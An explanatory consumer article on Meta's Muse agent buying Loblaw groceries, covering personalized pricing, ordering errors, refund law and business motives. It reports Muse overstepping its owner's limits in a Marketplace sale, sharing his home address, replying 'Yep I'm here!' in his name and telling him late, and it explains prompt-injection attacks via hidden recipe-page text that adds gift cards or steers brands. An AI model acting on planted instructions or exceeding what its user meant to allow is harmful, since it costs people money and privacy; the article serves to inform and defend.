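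By contrast, a store that lowers the price for everyone on Tuesday evenings isn't using personal information. Different prices at two of Loblaw's banners aren't personalized either, as long as every customer at a given store pays the same.

People with allergies could be especially exposed to surveillance pricing because they have fewer alternatives. *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Liberal MP Fares Al Soud asked a parliamentary committee witness, Sarah-Louise Ruder of the University of the Fraser Valley, whether people with religious or medical food restrictions could end up paying more. Ruder said this was "absolutely" the case and had already happened in the United States. Renjie Butalid of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gave the example of a parent who urgently needs baby formula, and recommended a general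 ban.

Muse holds information that such a system could use, including the shopper's allergies, favourite brands, budget and the date of the dinner. If Muse sent the store the shopper's $90 budget, the store would know that the shopper could pay more for an $80 basket. Muse can avoid this by withholding the budget and adding up the prices itself.

An agent could also make personalized pricing harder. If Muse requests catalogue prices without identifying the shopper, Loblaw has little to base a personal price on. Muse could look for a cheaper loaf that is just as safe, which reduces the store's power over a customer with few alternatives.

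#### What the Privacy Commissioner told Parliament

Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne discussed the practice with the House of Commons ethics committee on 23 November 2026, five days after the Loblaw launch. He told MPs that PIPEDA's existing requirements apply, and announced a consultation that will lead to guidance in the new year. His office's news release about the hearing did not mention Muse or Loblaw.

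The Commissioner's office has received no complaints about personalized pricing, according to NetNewsLedger's *Privacy commissioner plans guidance on prices tailored to personal data* (2026). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that personalized pricing isn't happening, because a customer who pays $7.50 for bread normally can't tell that someone else paid $6.50.

The Competition Bureau consulted nearly 200 businesses, organizations and consumers and heard concerns about personalized pricing, loyalty discounts and other practices, according to The Canadian Press' *Competition Bureau says Canadians concerned about complex grocery pricing practices* (2026). The bureau said complex pricing could make it harder to compare prices, and it plans to publish its recommendations next spring.

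New federal rules on surveillance pricing are unlikely to take effect before 2028, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). The government says Bill C-36 could be used against surveillance pricing, but the bill doesn't mention the term, The Canadian Press noted in November.

#### Do Loblaw or Muse do this?

There is no published evidence that Loblaw sets different shelf prices for different people, or that Muse uses a shopper's data to change what they pay.

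PC Optimum personalizes members' offers based on what they buy. The Commissioner's definition covers offers as well as prices, so the programme seems to fit it, even if everyone pays the same at the till. Many members like these offers, and PIPEDA doesn't ban them. But a customer who always buys the same gluten-free bread could get a smaller discount than someone the store is trying to win over.

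A shopper can check for personal pricing by asking a friend to look up the same product on the store's website while Muse looks it up, with the friend signed out and using the same store and package size. A difference wouldn't prove that the price is personal, since Muse might have an outdated price or Loblaw might charge all Muse users more. Researchers could get a clearer answer by setting up many accounts with different purchase histories and checking the price of the same basket on all of them at the same time.

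## What mistakes and attacks can affect an order, and how well do the safeguards work?

An order can go wrong because Muse makes a mistake, does something the shopper didn't mean to allow, or follows instructions planted by an attacker. The safeguards are best at preventing purchases the shopper doesn't know about, and less effective at catching a wrong item in a long basket. Meta warns that Muse will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes target it.

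### Mistakes, overstepping and attacks

Suppose a shopper writes to Muse on a Monday: "Sort out the food for Saturday's barbecue. We need six lemons."

Muse could make an honest mistake, such as ordering six bags of lemons or booking pickup for the following Saturday.

Muse could also place an order the shopper never agreed to, even if every item is right. For example, the shopper might only want a basket to look over, but Muse places the order because the shopper approved a similar one last week.

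An attack requires a third party, such as someone who hides instructions for AI agents in a recipe page. Muse might open that page while looking for a marinade and find instructions to add three $100 gift cards to the basket and send the codes to a stranger.

A clearer request prevents many mistakes, and narrower permissions prevent Muse from overstepping. Neither offers much protection against an attacker, who is trying to make Muse ignore the shopper's request.

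### The Toronto keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto man who reviews consumer technology online, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, for a day. Muse did more than he expected. Robb, who was selling a small keyboard for $15, said he "went into it like a guinea pig" (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*).

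Chatbots Behaving Badly, a website by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes how Robb set up the task. He gave Muse his address as the pickup location and told it to keep its messages to buyers "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time".

Muse accepted a $10 offer and sent the buyer Robb's address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter, but Robb wasn't home and didn't know about the sale. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" The family gave up at 9:38, and the buyer left Robb a negative rating. Muse told Robb what had happened only late that night, after sending the buyer an apology in Robb's name, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*.

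Robb had taken "Allow Always" to mean that Muse could answer messages without asking him each time, but he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. When he asked why it had shared the address, Muse replied that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission. It added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." This explanation fits the events, but a language model can give a plausible reason for an action that isn't the real one, so Meta's logs would be better evidence.

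David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, contacted Robb to find out what had happened. He wrote on X that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that it had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed this, saying Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had shown up. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) notes that it was unclear at the time whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an approval it already had.

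Both men could be right. Robb did press "Allow Always", and Muse may then have had no reason to ask again. In that case, the permission system worked as Meta built it but still allowed a sale he didn't want. Meta can fix a bug, but some people will misunderstand a permission prompt however well it works. Robb later partly blamed the permission settings and said the prompt was easy to overlook.

Robb also said that after he told Muse to stop sharing his address, he tested it with friends and it gave out the address again. If so, an instruction in the chat may not be enough. A shopper who writes "never order anything without asking me" should also check which standing permissions Muse has.

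#### Could this happen with groceries?

The keyboard sale did not involve Loblaw, which connected to Muse about seven weeks later. But a grocery order also involves a home address, a routine task and messages that Muse might answer on the shopper's behalf.

For example, an employee picking the order might ask whether a different brand of pitas is all right. An agent with permission to reply could write "Sure, thanks!" without checking the new brand for sesame. The shopper would have approved the purchase and automatic replies, but not those pitas. Loblaw hasn't said whether such messages would reach Muse.

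It is unclear whether Muse offers "Allow Always" for grocery purchases. If the order goes through Link, the shopper has to confirm the payment there too, so a standing permission in Muse wouldn't be enough to spend money. It might still be enough to send a message or give out an address.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives Meta's instructions, the shopper's request and any web page Muse opens all as text. Developers train the model to follow the instructions and treat the page as information, but it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this confusion by planting instructions in a page. People may not see the planted text, because an attacker can put white letters on a white background and the software will still read them.

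Someone could attack the barbecue order by publishing a recipe page with hidden instructions. Muse finds the page while planning the menu, and the harness adds its text to the conversation. If Muse Spark treats the hidden instructions as part of its task, it sends the harness a request to add the gift cards. The shopper then gets an approval request for a basket that costs $300 more than it should.

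A shopping agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as recipes, reviews, product descriptions and captions on Instagram videos. If the shopper has connected an email account, anyone who knows the address can also send Muse text by email.

Loblaw's catalogue is probably safer than the open web because Loblaw decides what goes into it. But Muse may also read a recipe site during the same task, so the order could be unsafe even if the catalogue is clean.

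Most shoppers would notice an extra $300 in gift cards. A dishonest supplier could instead tell agents to choose its cereal, using a sentence hidden in a product description. Shoppers would be less likely to notice this, because the approval request would show an ordinary cereal at an ordinary price. An attacker could also steal information, for instance by telling Muse to send the household's address to another website. The shopper wouldn't see a payment request, because this involves no purchase.

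#### How well does Muse resist it?

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that, like many comparable models, Muse Spark is "susceptible" to prompt injection when it acts as an agent. It is also susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps rewording a prompt until the model breaks its own rules. The report covers an earlier version, which Meta released as the model behind Meta AI, so the current version may do better.

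Meta says it trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection. It assumed this wouldn't always work, so according to Sheasha, it designed the system as if the agent might already be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Separate models look for injected instructions, Muse never receives the real passwords, and Sentinel checks what goes out.

Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one. Suppose Muse Spark falls for one hidden instruction in 100, the separate models miss one in 10 of those, and the shopper overlooks one in five of the resulting baskets. If these failures are independent, the attack works once in 5,000 attempts:

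1/100 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/5,000

These rates are invented, and real failures probably wouldn't be independent, because wording that works against one model often works against others. An attacker can also try many versions of the text, or put it where many agents will read it. If 50,000 people's agents opened the same recipe page, an attack that works once in 5,000 tries would still affect about 10 people.

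The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A useful test would also report how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt their wording, and whether they were trying to change a purchase or steal data. It would have to be run on Muse with all its safeguards, since Muse Spark alone may be much easier to fool.

### Security flaws and rewards

Meta pays outsiders to report flaws in Muse. It ran a private reward programme before the launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September, with rewards of up to US$300,000. Reporting a successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to US$130,000.

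These are large sums for a flaw that affects one person, and they give skilled researchers a good reason to look. They also suggest that Meta takes such attacks seriously. But they don't measure how hard Muse is to attack, and the programme can only reveal flaws that someone finds and chooses to report.

Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers found flaws in the isolation of users' virtual computers before the launch, and that outside researchers have found other security problems since. Meta fixed those early flaws with urgent patches in the weeks before the release, as Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026) also reported.

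According to an internal Meta post that Koebler saw, this work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". So some of it seems to have continued after people had started using Muse. An anonymous source at Meta complained of "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' views, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch isn't necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

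Later in September, Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse after an outside researcher reported another flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's emails and files. Meta initially rated it third-highest on a five-point severity scale.

Malicious software already on a user's Mac could have used a flaw in the Muse app to take control of the agent. Meta released a fix within a day, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). On 24 November, six days after the Loblaw launch, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page reach a user's private chats.

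Flaws that Meta has fixed no longer endanger people with the updated software. But several serious flaws came to light in Muse's first 11 weeks, and others probably remain. For a grocery shopper, an attack is more likely to expose private information, such as an address, a guest's allergy or old messages, than to result in stolen groceries. The new warning can't help people spot an attack, but it may persuade some to connect fewer accounts.

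### Do people read what they approve?

An approval request keeps Muse from spending money without the shopper's knowledge, but only if the shopper reads it. According to Axios, Meta tried to keep people from approving requests out of habit by designing Muse to request approval for more sensitive actions and carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized.

This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on Muse's criteria for sensitive information matching the user's. In Toronto, Muse apparently gave out a home address without asking again.

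Even with one request a week, shoppers can get into the habit of approving baskets without reading them. If Muse gets 19 baskets out of 20 right, a shopper who approves every basket unread makes the right decision 95% of the time and saves a few minutes each week. The wrong basket looks much like the others, so the shopper may not notice the mistake until unpacking the groceries.

#### Why a 40-item basket is hard to check

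If each line in a basket shows a product, size, quantity and price, a shopper with 40 items has 160 details to check. On a phone that fits eight items on the screen, the list fills five screens. Checking it at four seconds an item takes nearly three minutes, which is a long time for someone who used Muse to avoid doing the shopping.

Most mistakes also look plausible. A small tin of tomatoes has almost the same name as a large one, and the shopper may not remember which the recipe needs. An item that Muse left out isn't on the screen. The total is little help, because a $4 mistake changes a $200 bill by only 2%.

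Suppose three of the 40 items are wrong. A careful shopper who notices each mistake 90% of the time will catch all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A shopper who skims and notices half the mistakes will catch all three 12.5% of the time. These rates are invented too, but they show why approval isn't good evidence that a basket is correct.

#### What would a useful summary show?

A good summary would put the decisions that matter most at the top and leave the full list below. For a weekly order, it might look like this:

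| What to check | Example |
|---|---|
| Store and time | No Frills, pickup on Saturday, 10 to 11 a.m. |
| Cost | $196 now, no more than $205 after weighing |
| New products | 6 of 40, shown with photographs |
| Unusual amounts | 6 bags of lemons (last order: 3 single lemons) |
| Guesses | 2% milk, because the request only said "milk" |
| Left out | Fresh dill, out of stock |
| Allergies | Sesame: no ingredient list for 2 products |

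The shopper can read this in under half a minute, and the lemons stand out. In the full list, "Lemons, 6" would look exactly like what the shopper asked for.

If Muse Spark writes the order summary, it may also repeat any misunderstanding of the request. An attacker who has taken control of the agent could make it describe three gift cards as "barbecue supplies". Ordinary software should therefore take the store, date, address, quantities and total directly from the order and compare them with previous orders. The model is still useful for explaining its guesses, such as how it interpreted an ambiguous request for "milk", because ordinary software can't do that.

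Before approving an order, a shopper can ask Muse for a summary: "List anything new, anything you guessed, anything you couldn't find, and any amount that differs from last time." Muse writes the summary itself and could make mistakes in it, so it's still worth checking the date, store and total on the checkout screen.

### Which failures can still get through?

The next table shows how Muse's safeguards would apply to a grocery order. It relies on Meta's and Stripe's descriptions of the safeguards, not on tests of the Loblaw connection.

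| Failure | What limits it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong size or quantity | The approval request | A plausible mistake in a long basket |
| Wrong pickup day | The approval request, if it shows the date | The right weekday in the wrong week |
| An order the shopper didn't mean to place | The approval request, plus Link's confirmation if the order uses Link | Actions other than payment, under a standing permission |
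| Hidden text that adds gift cards | The separate safety models, the approval request and any spending limit | A small addition within the limit |
| Hidden text that promotes a brand | The separate safety models | An ordinary product at an ordinary price |
| A security flaw that exposes private data | Isolation, Sentinel and Meta's fixes | Theft that involves no purchase |

Money is the easiest thing to protect, because a spending limit on the card caps the loss even if every other safeguard fails, and the shopper may recover some of it. An address or a guest's medical details have no similar protection, because they can't be taken back once a stranger has seen them.

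Shoppers can reduce that risk by limiting what Muse can access. Veronica Rivera, who researches security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys. Muse doesn't need to read email to buy groceries, so someone who uses it only for that can leave other accounts disconnected and choose one-time permissions where Muse offers them.

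None of the incidents described above involved a Loblaw order, and most came to light before Loblaw opened its catalogue to Muse, so they can't show how often Loblaw orders go wrong. Calculating that rate would require the number of orders and the number of errors, including small ones that most customers would never report, such as a wrong tin or missing dill.

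## Who bears the loss when an order is wrong?

The shopper usually pays first and then has to ask for a refund. If the store packed the wrong item or charged the wrong price, Loblaw is the obvious company to ask. If Muse made the mistake and the shopper approved it, the shopper may well bear the loss. No Canadian court appears to have decided a case about a purchase made by a customer's own AI agent.

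The table applies four possible mistakes to the souvlaki dinner.

| Mistake | Who made it | What the shopper approved | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tubs of ice cream instead of one | Muse | Ten tubs, perhaps without noticing | Loblaw for a return, then Meta |
| Hummus instead of tzatziki | The store | Tzatziki | Loblaw |
| Feta at $7.50 instead of $6.50 | Loblaw or Muse | Depends on the total at approval | Loblaw |
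| Pitas that contain sesame | The manufacturer, Loblaw or Muse | Pitas that Muse had supposedly checked | Depends on the cause |

### Muse orders ten tubs instead of one

Ordering ten tubs instead of one, at $7.00 each, raises the total at the approval step from $86.28 to $149.28. A one-time-use card limited to $90 would decline the payment. Without a limit, a shopper who approves baskets out of habit will buy all ten, and Loblaw will have done nothing wrong by supplying them.

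The shopper has the best chance of avoiding a loss if they notice the mistake before an employee picks the order, when the store may still be able to change it. Afterwards, a store might take back nine bags of rice, but it can't resell ice cream that has spent an hour in someone's car.

#### Does the order bind the shopper?

Loblaw probably has a contract for the ten tubs whether or not the shopper reviewed the basket first. Under Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*, an "electronic agent" can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to a transaction "without review by an individual at the time", which Loblaw's checkout software does. Muse may not fit this definition if the shopper reviews the basket first, but then the approval is much like clicking "Place order" on a website.

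The Act also has a rule for mistakes, in section 21. Suppose someone shopping on Loblaw's own website types 10 instead of 1. Loblaw can't enforce the order if all of these are true:

- The error is material, meaning it matters to the transaction.
- Loblaw's software gave the person no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- The person told Loblaw promptly after noticing.
- The person followed Loblaw's instructions for returning or destroying any goods received, and didn't benefit materially from them. (Eating the ice cream would be a problem.)

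This rule poorly fits a buyer whose own software makes the mistake. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with "another person's electronic agent", and here Muse made the error. The shopper would gain little by arguing that Muse is Meta's electronic agent since it runs on Meta's computers. The rule would then only stop Meta from enforcing a transaction, and Loblaw is the party that wants to keep the money.

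A better argument is that Muse is a tool, like a keyboard that repeats a digit, so its error counts as the shopper's own error in dealing with Loblaw's software. A court might accept this. The shopper would still have to show that they had no opportunity to correct the quantity, which is difficult if the approval request listed ten tubs. The shopper's case is much stronger if the request showed only a total and "groceries for dinner", though Loblaw could reply that Meta designed the screen.

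Ontario's rule follows the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, a model statute that the Uniform Law Conference of Canada adopted in 1999 for the provinces to copy or adapt. *Electronic Commerce Legislation* (2011), a list from Saskatchewan's financial regulator, the FCAA, shows that most provinces and territories have a statute on electronic commerce. Ontario's explanatory note to the bill mentions communication automated "at one or both ends", so the drafters foresaw buyers with software, but they wrote the rule on errors only for a person dealing with someone else's software.

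Ordinary contract law fills some of this gap. A buyer can generally escape a mistaken order if the seller knew, or should have known, about the mistake. This rule wouldn't help much with ten tubs of ice cream, which could be for a birthday party, but it might if Muse ordered four hundred.

The shopper can't sue Muse itself. *Spirits in the Material World*, a legal article about software that makes contracts, lists as one difficulty that only legal persons can contract, and considers treating such software as a legal person. Canadian law hasn't done so, so any claim has to be against a company.

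#### Who might refund the $63?

If the shopper paid through Link, Stripe's wallet, Link won't review a refund request for a purchase they didn't intend. It tells people to contact the agent platform, here Meta, about an agent's error. The shopper can also dispute the charge with their bank, but if they approved an order for ten tubs and ten tubs arrived, it isn't an obvious case of fraud or non-delivery.

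Meta's launch announcement promised approval requests and an audit trail, but it did not promise refunds for Muse's own mistakes. The terms the shopper accepted matter more than the announcement. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The terms for Canadian Muse users may differ, but they are worth checking for a similar clause.

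Such a clause may also not be fully enforceable. In Ontario and Quebec, a business generally can't use its terms to remove customers' rights under consumer law. Quebec also generally forbids merchants from excluding responsibility for their own acts. It is less certain how these rules apply to a free app.

Refund rules could vary by payment method. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reported that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three checkout paths, so the shopper should check the receipt to see which company took the payment.

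### The store sends the wrong item

Muse ordered tzatziki and the shopper approved it, but an employee packed hummus. This is the easiest of the four cases because Muse's involvement hardly matters. Provincial sale of goods laws generally let a buyer reject goods that don't match their description, and the shopper should ask Loblaw for a refund. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* also makes the seller, not Stripe, responsible for returns, refunds and the quality of goods.

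Loblaw hasn't announced separate refund rules for Muse orders, so its usual online terms presumably apply. Business Quarter reported that the British supermarket Sainsbury's kept responsibility for delivery, changes, cancellations and customer service when it connected to Muse. If Loblaw has a similar arrangement, customers can deal with the store as they would after any online order.

A substitution is harder to dispute if the shopper agreed to accept substitutes, and Muse might have agreed for them by leaving a box ticked at checkout. In a review of PC Express, moneyGenius reports that employees choose a similar product at a similar price and warn the customer before pickup, which gives the customer a chance to swap it, but that some substitutes are "just wrong".

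Food Basics, another Canadian grocer, charges the price of the original item or the substitute, whichever is lower, according to its *Returns and exchanges* policy. Customers can return a substitute at pickup, or to any of its stores within 14 days. If Loblaw followed the same rule, the shopper would not have paid extra for the more expensive tzatziki in the souvlaki order, and the final bill would have been $89.03 instead of $92.03.

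### The price differs from the one Muse showed

Suppose Muse wrote that the feta cost $6.50, but the receipt shows $7.50. Muse may have misread Loblaw's catalogue, or the catalogue may have been out of date. The shopper needs to know which total they approved. If that total included feta at $7.50, they agreed to the higher price, even if an earlier message from Muse was wrong. If Loblaw raised the price after approval, the shopper has a good case for getting the dollar back.

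In July, Loblaw (2026) denied using personal data to charge some customers more for groceries, stating that all customers at a given store pay the shelf price. A shopper can cite this statement if Muse displays a price that differs from the shelf price, but it isn't a promise that Muse will always display the current price.

Quebec's law is stricter than most because it forbids merchants from charging more than the advertised price. It is an open question whether a price counts as advertised when it appears in a catalogue that only software reads. Quebec also requires many shops with scanners to compensate customers when the till charges more than the price indicated in the store. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Price Accuracy Policy* describes shelf labels and cash registers, so it would be hard to apply to a price in a chat with Muse.

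Provincial laws on online purchases may help more. In Ontario, for purchases above a small minimum, a seller generally has to disclose the price and other main terms before the sale, let the customer correct errors and accept or decline, and then supply a copy of the agreement. A customer who doesn't get these things can cancel within a set time. Customers have no general right to cancel an online purchase because they changed their minds.

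These rules assume that a person is looking at a web page. If Loblaw sends the $5.00 pickup fee to Muse, and Muse leaves it out of its message to the customer, Loblaw could argue that it disclosed the fee to software the customer chose, and the customer could answer that they never saw it. The same argument could arise over the ten tubs if Loblaw's software let Muse correct the quantity but never showed the quantity to the customer.

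Few people will pursue a company over a dollar, but if the same one-dollar error affected 100,000 orders, customers would together lose $100,000. A regulator or a class action is therefore more likely than an individual claim to settle who bears the loss.

### A product contains the allergen

The shopper told Muse that Maya is allergic to sesame, but the pitas in the order contain it. A refund covers the $7.00 pitas, but a serious reaction could cost Maya weeks of pay. Who might owe her compensation depends on what caused the mistake.

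| Cause | Whom a claim would probably target |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer left sesame off the label | The manufacturer |
| The label lists sesame, but Loblaw's catalogue doesn't | Loblaw, and perhaps Meta for relying on it |
| The catalogue lists sesame, but Muse chose the pitas anyway | Meta |
| An employee substituted pitas made with sesame | Loblaw, if it handled the substitution carelessly |

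Loblaw has a good defence in the last case if nobody told the store about the allergy. Food Basics warns customers with allergies to check the ingredients of substitutes, and a court might expect a careful shopper to do so even without a warning.

In every case except the first, someone could have found the sesame by reading the package. Canadian courts can reduce an injured person's compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. But Maya may have had no chance to read the package, because her host served the pitas on a plate. She never accepted Muse's terms, so Meta would have trouble using them against her. She might also have a claim against her host, though few guests would want to sue.

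#### What the Air Canada case adds

The best-known Canadian decision on a company's responsibility for its AI is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this by saying the discount wasn't available after travel. Moffatt booked the flights and applied, but Air Canada refused the discount.

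To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them inaccurate information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

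The Air Canada case would help a shopper most if Muse had written "these pitas are sesame-free". Meta offers Muse to the public as its own product, so it would have trouble arguing that Muse is responsible for its own statements. The case gives little reason to hold Loblaw to what Muse wrote, because Muse isn't part of Loblaw's website. Loblaw's position would be closer to Air Canada's if its own catalogue had left out the sesame.

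The case is less useful for the order of ten tubs, because Moffatt relied on a false statement, whereas the shopper is complaining about something Muse did. The two cases would be much more alike if the approval request had said "one tub" and Muse had ordered ten. Meta could also defend itself with its terms and its warning that Muse makes mistakes. Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant part of its contract, a mistake Meta's lawyers are unlikely to make.

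The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes. Hedley (2024), a legal scholar, called the decision "a low-level decision" in an email to colleagues and found its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools that companies program in advance. A higher court could well reach the same result in a dispute over a Muse order, but it would have to consider that Meta doesn't sell the groceries and that its software acts for the buyer.

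### Do Link's purchase protections cover groceries?

Meta promoted Muse as the first AI agent with Link's purchase protections, which are free insurance for some purchases. These protections don't cover food and probably don't cover Canadians at all. Link's *What's covered with protections?* lists the limits for each claim in US dollars.

| Protection | Limit per claim | Does it cover food? |
|---|---|---|
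| Damage, loss and theft | US$500 | No |
| No-fee returns | US$250 | No |
| Price protection | US$500 | No |
| Refund guarantee (for Muse purchases) | US$1,000 | No |

Link's damage protection excludes products that can spoil or be consumed, and *What’s not covered for damage, loss, and theft protection?* gives food as an example. Its refund guarantee, price protection and return fee protection also exclude consumables and perishables, according to *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* and the matching help pages for the other two. The feta therefore wouldn't qualify, though a frying pan from the same store might.

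Link's pages conflict on whether the protections cover Canada. The page with the limits says the protections are available wherever Muse is, which would include Canada. But in the legal terms, effective 8 September, Link (2026) restricts them to residents of the United States and refers to Muse purchases made there. The legal terms are the safer guide. Under them, Stripe isn't the insurer and owes the customer nothing if the insurer refuses to pay.

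Link has a separate refund process for payment problems. A shopper may get a refund if the store charged them twice, if the charge was fraudulent, or if it went through without their biometric approval. They should normally ask the store first, and must apply to Link within 120 days. Link refunds the purchase amount up to $500, so a household charged twice for a $200 grocery order could get the full duplicate charge back.

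### What have consumer regulators said?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has given the most specific guidance. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published in March 2026, it tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. If an agent handles refunds, for example, the CMA says the business should design it with customers' legal rights in mind and have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges.

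That guidance mainly concerns software that works for the seller. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA has also considered agents that work for the buyer, in a policy paper that includes an example of an agent that monitors prices, negotiates and makes purchases.

On 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that the same consumer law applies to it as to any other product. Companies must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta had changed its terms after talks with the regulator, but that the CMA didn't say which clauses had changed, so it is hard for Canadians to find out whether Meta made the same changes in Canada.

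British regulators have also set up a shared system for reporting problems with Muse and similar agents. Canadian consumer regulators don't appear to have issued comparable guidance on buyers' agents. Quebec shoppers can still complain about online purchases to the province's Office de la protection du consommateur.

### Who should pay for Muse's mistakes?

The argument for leaving the loss with shoppers is that they approved the order and know best what they want. They can check the basket in a few seconds, while neither company can know whether a household really wants ten tubs of the same product. If Meta or Loblaw refunded every purchase that a customer regretted, other customers would pay for the refunds. But this argument is weaker when the approval screen makes a mistake hard to spot.

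Meta is the only one of the three that can fix Muse. It also designs the approval screen and could spread the losses over many users. If one order in 100 contained a mistake that cost $20, refunding them all would cost an average of 20 cents an order. Some people would invent mistakes to get refunds, but Muse keeps records of both the request and the order, so Meta could often check a claim easily.

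Loblaw profits from the sale and controls the catalogue. It may know that this shopper has never bought more than two tubs at once, and could ask whether ten is right before accepting the order. But Loblaw can't see what the shopper wrote to Muse. If it had to pay whenever Muse misunderstood someone, it might reasonably limit what Muse can buy.

Meta seems the fairest party to pay for the ten tubs of ice cream, provided the shopper's request was clear. A shopper who wrote "one tub of ice cream" has a much better claim against Meta than one who wrote "enough ice cream for everyone". Loblaw should pay when its employees make a mistake or its prices or product data are wrong, as it would for any online order.

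## What do Loblaw and Meta gain from the arrangement?

Loblaw can reach shoppers while they are still deciding what to eat. Meta could get people to return to Muse each week to buy groceries, and possibly gain a new source of income. Neither company has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Loblaw pays Meta for each order, Meta pays Loblaw for access to the catalogue, or neither pays the other.

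### Loblaw's earlier AI shopping services

Loblaw started work on its first service of this kind in the fall of 2025, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would accept apps from other companies. Steinberg told The Canadian Press that Loblaw built its app "the moment we found out".

The app launched as a beta (test) version on 12 February 2026. According to *Loblaw to let ChatGPT order your groceries* (Sagan, 2026), Steinberg wrote on LinkedIn that many people in Canada already ask ChatGPT what to make for dinner, and that they could now shop its suggestions without leaving ChatGPT. They still have to pay in PC Express.

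Loblaw announced its collaboration with Google the same month. On 25 February, chief executive Per Bank told investors that the OpenAI and Google partnerships were both firsts in Canadian retail, according to the transcript of Loblaw's *Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). He said they put AI into tools that Canadians already use every day.

In September, Loblaw launched a chatbot in its PC Health app. It processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). The questions were about health, so they show that Loblaw's customers will talk to a chatbot, but not that they will buy groceries from one.

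By November, when it added Muse, Loblaw had connected its shops to assistants from three technology companies in just over nine months. This makes it less dependent on any one of them. If Meta changed its terms, Loblaw could still reach people through ChatGPT and Google.

### What Loblaw gains

Someone who asks Muse for a taco recipe may not have chosen a store yet. Without Muse, they might look at a few flyers or go to whichever store is on the way home. If Muse can turn the recipe into a Loblaw basket straight away, Loblaw may get the order before a rival can compete for it.

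Online orders are still a small part of Loblaw's business. Loblaw (2026) reported that online sales rose 18.1% in 2025 to about $4.6 billion, roughly 7% of its $63.9 billion in retail revenue. Bank told investors that the online share of sales at its discount banners had doubled in a year.

A fairly small number of regular users could therefore make a difference to Loblaw's online sales. If 100,000 households each spent $100 a week through Muse, the total would be $520 million a year, which is less than 1% of Loblaw's retail revenue but 11% of its online sales. Some of those households would have bought the same food from Loblaw anyway, so not all of that would be new revenue.

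Loblaw also faces competition from Walmart Canada, whose online sales rose 36% in its latest quarter, the fourth in a row with growth above 30%, according to Rivett (2026) in *Walmart Canada E-Commerce Sales Jump 36%*. Loblaw's online sales grew 17% in its third quarter. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the companies sell different mixes of goods and may have started from different sales levels. While its sales grew, Walmart's spending on lower prices and higher wages reduced its Canadian operating income.

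None of these results can show what Muse has done for Loblaw, because its third quarter ended before it opened its catalogue to Muse.

### What Loblaw risks

A shopper who orders through Muse may see only a basket and a total, without the offers, new products and advertising that Loblaw shows in its PC Express app. Meta then decides how much of Loblaw's shop the customer sees.

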